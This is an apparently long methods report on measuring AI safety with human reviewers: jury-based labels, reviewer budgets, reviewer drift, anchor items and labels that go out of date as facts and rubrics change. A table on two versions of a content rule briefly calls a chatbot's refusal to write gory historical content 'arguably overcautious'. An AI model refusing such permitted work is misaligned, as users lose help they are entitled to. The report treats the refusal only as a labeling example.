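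The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives one answer per comment. A version given people's groups but not their identities was off by 0.81. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from information about individuals, which is a good reason not to use one "typical" member to represent a group.

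Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to each design a jury, and could analyse 16 of the designs. In these juries, the share of non-White people was 2.9 times that in the original data, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times. The resulting verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 14% of comments. Some of that difference may come from the new prediction model rather than the make-up of the juries. The difference is also not evidence that the verdicts improved.

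Someone must still choose the jury and the threshold, and Gordon and colleagues argue that the people who build a classifier should do so openly. A standard dataset already has an implicit jury, which in their data was 74% White. This is a good argument that a simple average isn't neutral, but it doesn't settle who should choose. An operator could try different juries until one gave the desired verdict, and the tool that finds the smallest change to a jury that reverses its verdict would make this easier.

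One safeguard would be to fix the jury and the threshold before looking at any verdicts, and to publish the smallest number of jury seats that would have to be reassigned to reverse each close verdict. The people affected should also know that the "jurors" are predictions, and that possibly no member of the jury has read the comment.

### More items or more reviewers per item?

A budget of 1,000 judgements could cover 1,000 items once each or 100 items ten times each. The better choice depends on what the team wants to measure. Let $N$ be the number of items and $K$ the number of reviewers per item. If reviewers' judgements are independent, the uncertainty in an overall rate is

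$$\text{variance}=\frac{V_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{V_{\text{reviewer}}}{NK}$$

where $V_{\text{item}}$ measures how much items differ from one another and $V_{\text{reviewer}}$ how much people differ on the same item. With a fixed budget, $NK$ doesn't change, so the second term is constant while the first shrinks as $N$ grows. For example, if $V_{\text{item}}$ is 0.06 and $V_{\text{reviewer}}$ is 0.10, judging 1,000 items once gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Judging 100 items ten times gives 2.6.

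Consistent with this reasoning, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were consistently more stable when reviewers judged each document once than when they judged half as many documents twice. The data contained only three ratings per item, so the experiments couldn't test the effect of collecting ten or a hundred.

A single label per item doesn't show how divided people are. If 30% of people would call a reply unsafe, most of a randomly chosen panel of three will call it unsafe 22% of the time. To estimate that share to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, a team needs about 80 reviewers for that one reply.

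Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated this trade-off with distributions fitted to real labels. They compared two models that assign labels, as an automated grader does. The better model followed the same distribution of labels as people, and the worse one was a version of it with random errors. They then looked for the smallest budget at which they could distinguish the two with a p-value of 0.05 or less.

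The best number of reviewers per item depended on the measure. For four of the five real datasets, one or two reviewers per item worked best for measuring how often a model's most common label matched the human majority. Measuring the distance between the full distributions of labels worked best with between 40 and 240 reviewers per item. For example, if 60% of people call an item safe and a model does so 80% of the time, the majority labels match but the distributions are 0.2 apart.

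Extra reviewers can make the first measure worse at identifying the better model, because they make the majority label more reliable for both models, which narrows the gap between their scores. In one simulation with 2,500 judgements in total, the better model scored higher in 86% of runs with one reviewer per item, 65% with ten and 41% with a hundred. With a hundred reviewers per item, the judgements also covered only 25 items, so ties may have been common.

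In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) advise using more items to match the majority and more reviewers to capture the range of opinion. They argue that the usual three to five reviewers are often too few, and that about 1,000 judgements can be enough with the right design. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison more reproducible than collecting fewer responses on more items.

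A safety test may still need many items despite these results. For DICES, the best design for comparing distributions had 80 reviewers per item and 500 judgements in total, or about six conversations. For one set of tweets about jobs, it had 240 reviewers per item and 250 judgements, enough for one tweet. So few items can work in a simulation where the worse model makes random errors everywhere. But a real model may be safe on insults and dangerous on medical advice, and six conversations would probably miss that. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't explore other kinds of error and couldn't afford to test their recommendations on newly collected data.

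### When the same people judge many items

The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* also treated each item as if new people had judged it. In practice, a strict reviewer affects every item they judge, so 1,000 judgements from 20 people contain less independent information than 1,000 judgements from 1,000 people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters.

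The researchers used a bootstrap, which creates many artificial datasets by drawing repeatedly from real data. In one version, they drew a new set of reviewers for each item. In another, they kept each reviewer's judgements together across items. Every reviewer in DICES had judged every conversation, so the researchers could do this for the whole panel. In the toxicity data that Gordon and colleagues also used, the same people had rated all 20 comments in a batch, so the researchers kept each batch intact.

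The table shows the smallest budget needed to distinguish the two models, with the best number of reviewers per item in brackets. In the bootstrap, 30% of the worse model's responses were randomly altered. D3code is an offensive-language dataset with reviewers from 21 countries.

| Dataset | What the models had to match | *Forest vs Tree* | Bootstrap, new reviewers for each item | Bootstrap, reviewers kept together |
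|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Majority label | 1,000 (1) | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) |
| DICES | Distribution | 500 (80) | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| D3code | Majority label | 2,500 (2) | 10,000 (100) | – |
| D3code | Distribution | 1,000 (140) | 1,000 (100) | – |
| Toxicity | Majority label | 2,500 (1) | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Toxicity | Distribution | 1,000 (120) | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |

Keeping reviewers together raised the budget needed for the majority label on the toxicity data from 500 to 2,500 judgements. The researchers tried only certain budgets, so the true requirement rose from somewhere between 250 and 500 to somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500. For DICES the listed budgets stayed the same, but the evidence at 5,000 judgements weakened, with the p-value rising from 0.019 to 0.045. When the worse model had only 20% of its responses altered, even 50,000 judgements were not enough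 to separate the models on the majority label.

The table also gives reason to doubt the advice to use few reviewers when matching the majority. The advice still holds for the toxicity data, but the best designs in the bootstrap had 40 reviewers per item for DICES and 100 for D3code. The two papers simulate data differently, and neither tests its designs on fresh judgements, so it is unclear which would better predict the result of a new study.

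The bootstrap is limited by the toxicity data, which contain about five ratings per comment. A simulated panel of 20 has to repeat the same few people's ratings, which Pandita and colleagues acknowledge is a poor substitute for a large panel. The case for tracking reviewers is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular number in the table. Tracking requires a persistent identifier for each reviewer, which many public datasets leave out. A team collecting new labels can also spread each reviewer's work across the whole test, so that one strict group does not judge an entire batch.

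## Do reviewers judge the same way as time passes?

The methods described so far give each reviewer one set of error rates for a whole project, which assumes that the reviewer judges the same way throughout. Reviewer drift is a change over time in how someone labels items of the same kind. It has several causes, which need different responses. For example, a tired reviewer needs a break, while a reviewer whose idea of "harmful" has changed may have noticed something the rubric leaves out.

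### Four kinds of change

Fatigue makes reviewers less careful as a session goes on, while learning makes them more accurate as they get used to the rubric and the material. Reviewers can also change their standard for what counts as harmful while staying just as careful. Random inconsistency has no trend: a reviewer may simply answer the same borderline item differently from day to day.

These changes leave different patterns in dated labels.

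| Change | Within a session | From one session to the next | Items that get a different label the second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Accuracy falls towards the end | Accuracy recovers after a rest | Mostly items judged late in a session |
| Learning | Accuracy rises early on | The gains last | Mostly items the reviewer first got wrong |
| Shifting standard | Little trend | The share of harmful labels moves and stays there | Borderline items, mostly in one direction |
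| Random inconsistency | No trend | No trend | Borderline items, equally in both directions |

A team needs the exact time of each label to detect reviewer fatigue, because a date alone doesn't show whether an item came first or last in a session.

The direction of the changes is often more informative than their number. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 transcripts in March and again in June, and 20 labels change. If 10 go from safe to harmful and 10 go the other way, random inconsistency could explain them all. If 18 go from safe to harmful and 2 go the other way, random inconsistency almost certainly can't explain them all, because 20 coin flips split that unevenly less than once in 2,000 tries. Self-agreement is 80% in both cases, so it can't be used alone to tell them apart.

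The team also has to choose which transcripts to repeat without regard to their first label. If it repeats only those the reviewer labelled harmful, any label that changes will change to safe, and a reviewer who is merely inconsistent will seem to have become more lenient.

### Fatigue within a session

The CIFAR-10H dataset contains the answers, in order, of 2,571 crowdworkers who each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cat and truck. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) compared each person's accuracy in the first and second halves of the session. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 people, half of whom had passed the dataset's attention checks.

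The 18 workers whose accuracy fell this far are only 0.7% of the total. If every worker had stayed 95% accurate, roughly the actual average, chance would have produced one or two drops that large, so most of the 18 are probably real. Harder images don't explain the drops, because other workers remained accurate on the same images.

However, not all of the individual records look like fatigue. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy around the middle of the session and then recovered fully, which looks more like a temporary lapse. The data therefore give little reason to think that most people tire over 200 easy images, but they show that a reviewer can pass the attention checks and still become much less accurate during a session.

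Harder work may be more tiring. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose clearance rate fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The same drop in a safety review would raise false alarms from 17 to 28 per 100 safe outputs.

### Judging the same items twice

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue that projects should measure reviewers' agreement with themselves as well as with each other, which helps separate inconsistency from real differences of opinion.

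In another 2023 study, *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability in Hate Speech Labelling*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran tested how time and a change of language affect repeated labels. Annotators agreed with their own earlier labels less often than labelling projects usually assume, but switching between English and German did not have the expected effect. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, describe the study as evidence that self-agreement falls over time.

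A single repeat after several months can't show how much of the inconsistency was there from the start. A better design would repeat some items after a day and others after three months. Random inconsistency should produce similar self-agreement at both gaps, apart from the effects of memory, while drift should lower it at the longer gap.

Markiewicz and colleagues tested whether reviewers improve with practice. They asked 25 people to identify techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues aimed at adolescents. The reviewers could choose any number of techniques from a list of 20. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, another 174 or 175 over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

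On average, the reviewers kept about 65% of their technique labels. Their agreement with themselves, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.442, compared with about 0.32 between different reviewers. The total number of labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, so a team that tracked only the total would have missed the drift.

Some of the changes had a clear direction. Use of the technique "Labeling" rose by 46% and use of "Liking" fell by 25%. The most common substitution was from "Liking" to "Labeling". If the changes had been random, about as many would have gone from "Labeling" to "Liking".

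The reviewers were faster and more confident the second time, but it is less clear that they became more accurate. Agreement between them rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, which was not statistically significant, and they rated their own performance lower.

In a more direct test, the researchers gave a language model 30 labelled dialogues as examples and measured how well it labelled the main set. It scored 0.536 with examples from the second round and 0.521 with examples from the first. But the same reviewers had labelled the main set, after the first round and a calibration session, so the test measures how closely each round resembles their later labelling. The score would rise even if they had all settled on a mistaken reading of the definitions. To show that the reviewers had learned, the researchers would need dialogues with independently established labels.

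One part of a judgement may also be more stable than another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and assigned each segment one of seven functions, such as negotiation or return. The expert repeated this for every myth, with five weeks to ten months between runs. The expert's self-agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.47 to 0.73 on where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 on their functions.

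The expert had designed the categories, so unfamiliarity is an unlikely explanation, but the categories had only names, without definitions. The study had only one reader, so it can't show how common the pattern is. A safety team could check whether its own reviewers repeatedly find harm at the same point in a conversation but put it in a different category each time.

### Does agreement fall as the gap between reviewers grows?

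Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. After a training round, the students worked through seven batches of 500. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, measured by Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one in five when there are five labels.

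They also grouped the tweets by the time between the first and last student's label.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The researchers suggest that people who label a tweet together have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases the same way. They recommend that everyone complete a batch within a short period, such as 48 hours, or label in shared online sessions.

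Gradual drift doesn't fit the table very well, though. People's standards should change little within an hour and more over a day, but agreement fell sharply after the first minute and was the same in the next two groups.

Copying or talking could explain the sharp fall. For a quarter of the tweets, all three students submitted their labels within the same minute. They typically took between 9 and 20 seconds per tweet, so a minute covered only a few tweets. This suggests that they were working at the same time and in the same order. The software hid their labels from each other, but it couldn't stop them from conferring if they were in the same room or on the same call.

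The paper doesn't test whether the students conferred. The timestamps could help show whether one student usually labelled first and the others then repeated that student's unusual choices. If they did confer, 0.98 overstates the quality of the labels. Shared sessions would also raise agreement by making reviewers less independent.

Differences between batches probably explain some of the rest. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the last, when the students were also approaching the end of the semester. They may have both spread out their work and taken less care because they were busy. These differences can't explain everything, since the 0.98 for nearly simultaneous labels is higher than the 0.92 for the whole first batch. But they could account for much of the difference between 0.80 and 0.65. The paper doesn't report a comparison of short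 and long gaps within the same batch, which would help to separate the explanations.

The evidence that students labelled on "autopilot" is also weak. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. If a reviewer's labels come in random order and $p_c$ is the share with label $c$, the expected run length is about

$$\frac{1}{1-\sum_c p_c^2}$$

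The final labels were roughly 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an expected run of 1.6 identical labels. A careful reviewer who met more neutral tweets, or who called more borderline tweets neutral, would also have longer runs.

Knowing which labels the students confused would help to distinguish carelessness from a shifting standard, but the paper contradicts itself on this. One passage reports that confusion between negative and neutral grew in later batches, while another describes that confusion as stable and cites a general increase across all pairs of labels. The first account would fit a shift in where the students drew the line between negative and neutral, while the second would better fit carelessness.

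### Criteria that change while people grade

Some reviewers change their standards because they learn what matters by looking at outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied nine practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that helps people write criteria for a language model's outputs and build automated graders that match their own grades. The practitioners needed criteria before they could grade, yet had to grade some outputs to work out what those criteria were. They added criteria when they noticed new kinds of failure and reinterpreted existing criteria, which the researchers called criteria drift.

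A safety reviewer might have a similar experience. Suppose the rubric bans instructions for tracking a person. After 40 transcripts, the reviewer meets one in which a chatbot explains how to read the location data in a photograph, and decides that this counts as a violation. If the reviewer passed the same advice in an earlier transcript, the two labels are now based on different rules. The later label may well be better, so the team would do better to add the new criterion to the rubric and re-review the earlier transcripts it affects than to push the reviewer back to the original standard.

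This was a small qualitative study of one tool, so we can't use it to estimate how many labels would change in a large safety review. But it suggests that teams should let reviewers explore a sample of outputs before finalizing the rubric, then discard or redo the labels from that stage.

### What happens when harmful items become rare

A reviewer's standard can also shift without their noticing. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a series of dots that ranged from very purple to very blue and asked whether each dot was blue. Half of the dots were on the blue side at first, but for some participants the researchers gradually reduced that share to 6%. As blue dots became rarer, these participants started calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Participants whose mix of dots stayed the same didn't show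 this shift.

People called more of the ambiguous dots blue as blue dots became rarer, even when the researchers warned them that this would happen, and when they instructed and paid them to be consistent. People called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue when the researchers made blue dots more common.

Levari and colleagues found similar shifts in two more complicated tasks. When threatening faces became rare, people judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening. When unethical research proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

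If safety reviewers behave like this, their labels will understate how much a model has improved. Suppose the true share of harmful outputs falls from 10% to 2%. The reviewers catch 90% of harmful outputs both before and after the improvement, but the share of safe outputs they wrongly flag rises from 5% to 10%. They would label 13.5% of outputs harmful before the improvement and 11.6% after it. The measured rate would fall by only about a seventh, although the true rate fell by four-fifths.

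Judging the unethical proposals is the closest of these tasks to safety review, but the experiments did not test people who label chatbot outputs over several months with a detailed rubric, gold items and colleagues to consult. A precise rubric might reduce the shift by leaving fewer cases open to interpretation. Rarity can also make people miss cases. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching cluttered images missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. A safety reviewer might therefore become more suspicious of ambiguous outputs and still overlook a dangerous sentence in a long transcript.

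In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) asked two people to mark annoying uses of a common phrase in scientific papers. The second batch focused on papers from 2026 but kept 100 examples from 2019, partly because the mix of examples can change how readily people apply a category. A safety team could add old, clearly harmful items to each batch to keep their share roughly constant, then exclude the old items when calculating the current model's rate of harmful outputs.

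### Hidden repeats and anchor items

Suppose reviewers label 8.3% of outputs harmful in March and 12% in June. In the meantime, the developer has updated the model and revised the rubric. Let $p$ be the true share of harmful outputs under the rubric, $c$ the reviewers' catch rate and $s$ their clearance rate. The share they label harmful is

$$h = p\,c + (1-p)(1-s)$$

Very different changes can produce the same rise.

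| What happened | True share harmful | Catch rate | Clearance rate | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5% | 90% | 96% | 8.3% |
| June, worse model | 9.3% | 90% | 96% | 12% |
| June, stricter reviewers | 5% | 90% | 92.1% | 12% |
| June, broader rubric | 9.3% under the new rubric, 5% under the old | 90% | 96% | 12% |

The June labels don't show which of these happened, and all three could have contributed. Collecting more June labels would make the 12% figure more precise but wouldn't help identify its cause.

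To solve this, the team has reviewers judge some of the same outputs in both months. A hidden repeat is an item sent back to the person who judged it earlier, with no sign that it is old. Anchor items are a fixed set that the team mixes into every batch for every reviewer, including people who joined later. Unlike a gold item, an anchor doesn't need an official label, because the team is checking whether reviewers still judge it the same way.

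Suppose the team saved 400 random outputs in March, when reviewers labelled 33 of them (8.3%) harmful. It mixes them into the June batch, and the reviewers now label 44 of them (11%) harmful. These outputs haven't changed, so about 2.7 points of the 3.7-point rise seem to come from the reviewers or the rubric, and the remaining point from the new outputs. To separate the effects of the reviewers and the rubric, the reviewers would also have to judge some of the saved outputs using the rubric's old wording.

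But even 400 anchors may be too few. If reviewers change 30 from safe to harmful and 19 from harmful to safe, the net change is 11. Its standard error is about 7, the square root of the 49 total changes, so random inconsistency could easily produce a net change that large.

Including more borderline anchors would let the team detect a shifting standard sooner, because clearly safe and clearly harmful ones rarely change label. But the measured size of the shift would no longer apply to ordinary outputs. One compromise is to keep a random set for adjusting the overall rate and a separate borderline set for detecting shifts early.

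Reviewers must also be unable to tell which items are old, so the team should put those items in random positions and remove dates and model names. Reviewers may still recognise an older model's style or remember a very strange transcript. A large pool of anchors lets the team use each one less often. The team also has to remove an anchor when a relevant fact or policy changes, because reviewers may then be right to label it differently.

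Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that reviewers in their own field relabel a small fixed set of tweets from the training batch at the start of each new batch. Like TeachPro's regular samples, these tweets would work better as a reminder than as a test. The students had discussed their disagreements on the training tweets, so they might remember the agreed answers. They would also relabel the tweets before tiring, so the check would miss any later fatigue.

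### Giving recent results more weight

Gold items can show whether a reviewer's accuracy has changed, as long as the items are equally difficult each time. Suppose a reviewer gets 45 of 50 right in January and 30 of 50 in June. Pooling the results gives an accuracy of 75%, which doesn't describe the reviewer well in either month.

A time-weighted estimate counts recent results more heavily. If result $k$ is $d_k$ months old and the half-life is $H$ months, its weight is

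$$w_k = 0.5^{\,d_k/H}$$

The estimated accuracy is the total weight of the correct results divided by the total weight of all results. With a half-life of two months, each January result is five months old in June and has a weight of $0.5^{2.5}$, or 0.177. The estimate is

$$\frac{0.177 \times 45 + 1 \times 30}{0.177 \times 50 + 1 \times 50} = \frac{37.96}{58.84} \approx 65\%$$

The answer depends on the half-life. A shorter half-life follows changes faster but uses less of the data, so the estimate is noisier. The last column shows the effective sample size, which is roughly how many equally weighted results would be as informative as the weighted data.

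| Half-life | Estimated accuracy in June | Effective number of results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 61% | 53 |
| 2 months | 65% | 67 |
| 6 months | 71% | 93 |
| No decay | 75% | 100 |

A team with enough history can choose the half-life that would have best predicted each new batch of gold results from the earlier ones. If a reviewer's accuracy fell suddenly, for example because they misread a new instruction, no half-life works very well, and it is better to find the date of the change and estimate accuracy separately before and after it.

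The 65% also applies only to June. When deciding how far to trust a January label, the team should give the most weight to gold results from around January. If the reviewer is equally accurate on harmful and safe items, a "harmful" label multiplies the odds that an item is harmful by 9 when accuracy is 90%, but by only 1.5 when it is 60%. Using the pooled 75% for both months would multiply the odds by 3, giving the January label too little weight and the June label too much.

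### Models that let accuracy vary

When there are too few gold items, researchers can try to model a reviewer's changing accuracy from the labels themselves. *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) uses a version of a particle filter, which represents each reviewer's accuracy by many weighted guesses.

In a simplified example, the filter starts with three equally weighted guesses of a reviewer's accuracy, 90%, 75% and 60%. Other evidence makes it 90% likely that an item is safe, but the reviewer labels it harmful. The probability of that label is 0.18 if the reviewer is 90% accurate, 0.30 if 75% and 0.42 if 60%. Weight therefore shifts towards the lower guesses, and the average falls from 75% to 71%. A second disagreement of the same kind lowers it to about 68%. The filter also lets the guesses move a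 little between labels, so it can follow a reviewer who improves or gets worse.

Donmez and colleagues then use the estimates to choose whom to ask next. They report that their method predicted the true labels better than asking everyone and taking a majority vote, and tracked accuracy "quite well" without gold items. But any such filter has to assume how quickly accuracy can change. Assuming too slow a change makes it react late to real drift, while assuming too fast a change makes it treat a few unlucky labels as a decline.

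Other models assume a particular pattern of change. In *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd*, Tu, Yu and colleagues (2019) assume that an ordinary worker's attention rises over the first tasks and then falls, and that the quality of their labels follows it. That could describe a single session, but a curve with one peak can't represent someone whose attention recovers after lunch. Their formula for attention also uses each task's number, but they state that this number doesn't indicate the order in which people completed the tasks, so it is unclear how the formula would apply to dated labels.

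Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data*, avoid fixing the speed or shape of the drift in advance. Their method covers tasks with two labels and at least three reviewers, who may be people or programs. If reviewers $i$ and $j$ have accuracies $a_i$ and $a_j$ and make mistakes independently, their rate of agreement minus their rate of disagreement is

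$$C_{ij}=(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1)$$

Three reviewers give three such equations, which are enough to find all three accuracies if everyone does better than chance. For example, if A, B and C are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate, A agrees with B on 74% of items and with C on 66%, while B and C agree on 62%. If A's accuracy falls to 70%, A's agreement drops to 62% with B and 58% with C, while B and C still agree on 62%, which suggests that A is the one who changed.

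The method compares agreement rates from shorter and longer periods to decide how much old data to use. It uses the longer period, which reduces random error, unless the rates differ by more than random error would explain. In that case, it uses the shorter one.

The paper's mathematical guarantee is weak for small groups. With three reviewers, each at least 70% accurate, and no drift, the paper's bounds require nearly 4 million items to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every accuracy estimate is within ten percentage points of the true value. Worst-case bounds are often very loose, so the method may do far better in practice, but these bounds offer little assurance to a team with a few thousand transcripts. The method also gives each reviewer a single accuracy figure, which can hide a serious failure. If 95% of outputs are safe, a reviewer who stops catching harm altogether loses less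 than five percentage points of accuracy.

Mou and colleagues used a neural network to decide when an automated classifier should pass an item to a person. The network learns how the person's accuracy tends to change and receives feedback on whether their recent answers were right. They tested it on simulated experts whose accuracy followed the records of real CIFAR-10H workers. For the worker who deteriorated after about 120 images, accounting for this decline raised the whole system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%. Accuracy was still 93.3% without feedback, because the network had already learned when this worker would decline. Feedback helped more when the simulated expert departed from the pattern in the training data, as a real reviewer might.

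| Model | How accuracy can change | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Donmez and colleagues | Step by step | How quickly accuracy can move |
| Tu and colleagues | With the number of tasks completed | The shape of the attention curve |
| Mazzetto and colleagues | At any speed | Independent mistakes, and reviewers who always do better than chance |
| Mou and colleagues | In patterns learned from past records | Future drift similar to past drift, or verified answers that reveal the difference |

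Statistical models that rely on agreement alone, such as Dawid–Skene, treat a bias shared by all reviewers as the truth. They can therefore miss drift that affects every reviewer. For example, reviewers may all start to call milder outputs harmful as harmful outputs become rarer. Anchor items, which are old outputs given to reviewers again, can reveal this change because reviewers will also label as harmful some outputs that they passed earlier.

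## When does a recorded judgement go out of date?

A recorded judgement can go out of date even if the reviewer's standards never change, because the facts, the rules or the model can change afterwards. An expired judgement was right when the reviewer made it, unlike a mistaken one, which was wrong from the start. Someone who finds today that an old judgement is wrong can't tell from that alone whether it expired or was mistaken, but the two cases require different corrections to past scores.

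SelfAware, a 2023 set of questions for testing language models, has an out-of-date answer that names China as the country with the most people. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Benchmarks Age* that the right answer is now India. United Nations demographers estimate that India overtook China in April 2023, so anyone who recorded "China" before then was right.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, provides an example of a recorded judgement that was wrong from the start. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, staff found a fault in the automatic grader for one problem in January 2026. They regraded the stored answers and credited five model versions with a correct solution, which meant that those versions' earlier scores had been too low.

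Suppose a model took a 100-question test in 2022 and matched the recorded answer on 70 questions. By 2026, checkers have found that 6 of the recorded answers have expired and 4 were always wrong. The model had matched 5 of the 6 expired answers. On 3 of the 4 mistaken ones, it had given the true answer and lost the mark, and on the fourth it was wrong either way. Its 2022 score should therefore rise to 73. Regrading the whole test with the 2026 answers would instead give 68, because the model would lose five marks for answers that were correct in 2022. The 68 is still useful to someone who uses the old model in 2026 and wants to know how often it is right.

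### What can change after a judgement

Four kinds of change can make a recorded judgement out of date. The table illustrates three of them with the router conversation from the start of the report.

| What changed | Example | What the old judgement still shows |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | India overtakes China in population | The answer was right on its date |
| The rules | A new rubric allows help for anyone who claims to have permission | The output broke the rubric of its time |
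| The model or its tools | An update makes the chatbot refuse such requests | The earlier version gave this output |
| The surrounding risk | The manufacturer removes the reset steps from its manual | How severe the output was at the time |

When a model changes, the label on its old output remains true of that output, but it may no longer describe the system people are using. The same can happen when the limits or tools around the model change. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 scored 25% on the main FrontierMath problems with a limit of 100,000 tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per problem, which it exceeded on 3% of them. With ten times the limit it scored 29%, though some of the difference may be chance, since each figure comes from a single run.

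In the same analysis, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because it was the only model with web search. A safety label can also depend on tools. A chatbot judged unable to find a stranger's address may be able to do so once the developer connects it to a search engine.

A change in the surrounding risk mostly affects severity. Reviewer A rated the router answer low in severity because the manufacturer printed the same steps in its manual. If the manufacturer removed them, A's reason would no longer hold, but the answer would stay in the same harm category under the rubric. Conversely, a chatbot adds less danger by repeating information once it is easy to find elsewhere, but the output still breaks any rule that bans it. A team that recorded severity and reasons separately from the labels can re-review them without redoing the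 labels.

### Two versions of one rule

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that sets out how its models should behave. In the first version, from May 2024, OpenAI told its models not to produce content unsuitable for a professional setting, which could include erotica and extreme gore. The February 2025 version kept the ban on erotica and extreme gore but allowed them in scientific, historical, news, artistic and other contexts where such content is appropriate.

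A reviewer who had applied the first rule literally would have to reverse some labels under the second.

| Output | May 2024 rule | February 2025 rule | What happens to the old label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very gory account of a battle, for a history lesson | Violation | Allowed | Reverses |
| A refusal to write that account | Correct | Arguably overcautious | Probably reverses |
| An explicit scene in a literary novel | Violation | Depends on whether it counts as artistic | Needs re-review |
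| Extreme gore with no such purpose | Violation | Violation | Holds |

The old label in the first row correctly records that the output broke the May 2024 rule, so it should stay in any report about compliance at that time. It can't count as a violation in a test of the newer rule.

Suppose reviewers labelled 30 of 1,000 outputs as violations under the first rule, and 12 of those fall under the new exceptions. The violation rate drops from 3% to 1.8% even though the outputs haven't changed. To find the 12, the team needs to know the context of each request. If the record contains only "violation: gore", someone has to reread all 30.

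New rules can also turn acceptable outputs into violations. If a red-teaming finding leads OpenAI to write a new policy, any earlier "no violation" label on the same kind of output goes out of date, even if it was correct when the reviewer recorded it.

### Outdated answers in five benchmarks

Facts are easier to check in bulk than policies or risks. Jiang and colleagues compared the recorded answers in five widely used sets of factual questions with what they found on the web on 18 and 19 July 2025.

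They first used a language model to pick out the questions whose answers can change, taking the majority of three judgements on each question. In a check on 150 questions, the model found every question that human reviewers considered time-sensitive and agreed with the reviewers on 90% of all 150. An automated search then looked for the current answer on Wikipedia and, if necessary, through a general web search. Finally, a language model compared the recorded answer, the current answer and the answers of eight models, and decided which stated the same fact.

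The paper's dataset drift score is the share of time-sensitive questions whose recorded answer differs from the current one. It ranged from 24% to 64%. The last two columns below, calculated from the paper's figures, cover each whole benchmark, including questions whose answers can't change.

| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Of these, reported outdated | Outdated share of all questions | Change in GPT-4o-mini's overall score with current answers |
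|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% | +0.2 points |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% | +0.6 points |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% | +1.3 points |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% | +3.1 points |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% | +1.7 points |

The last column uses the formula

$$\text{change in score} = \text{time-sensitive share} \times (\text{accuracy on current answers} - \text{accuracy on recorded answers})$$

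On TruthfulQA's time-sensitive questions, for example, GPT-4o-mini matched 51.3% of the current answers and 35.6% of the recorded ones. These questions make up a fifth of the benchmark, so the 15.6-point difference would change the model's overall score by about 3 points. Jiang and colleagues put more emphasis on how often a model lost the mark despite giving a current answer, which GPT-4o-mini did on 23.1% of the time-sensitive questions. That figure does not subtract the marks the model would lose if the outdated answers it had matched were updated.

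The reported share of outdated answers in BoolQ, 63.78%, is almost certainly too high. GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer on 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. On 17.1% it matched the current answer but not the recorded one, so on the remaining 60.7% it matched both. If one answer matches both, they should be the same, so at most 39% of the recorded answers could be outdated. The shares reported for BoolQ and Natural Questions, 63.78% and 24.19%, are also identical to Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the current answers to those benchmarks, so someone may have copied the wrong numbers into the paper.

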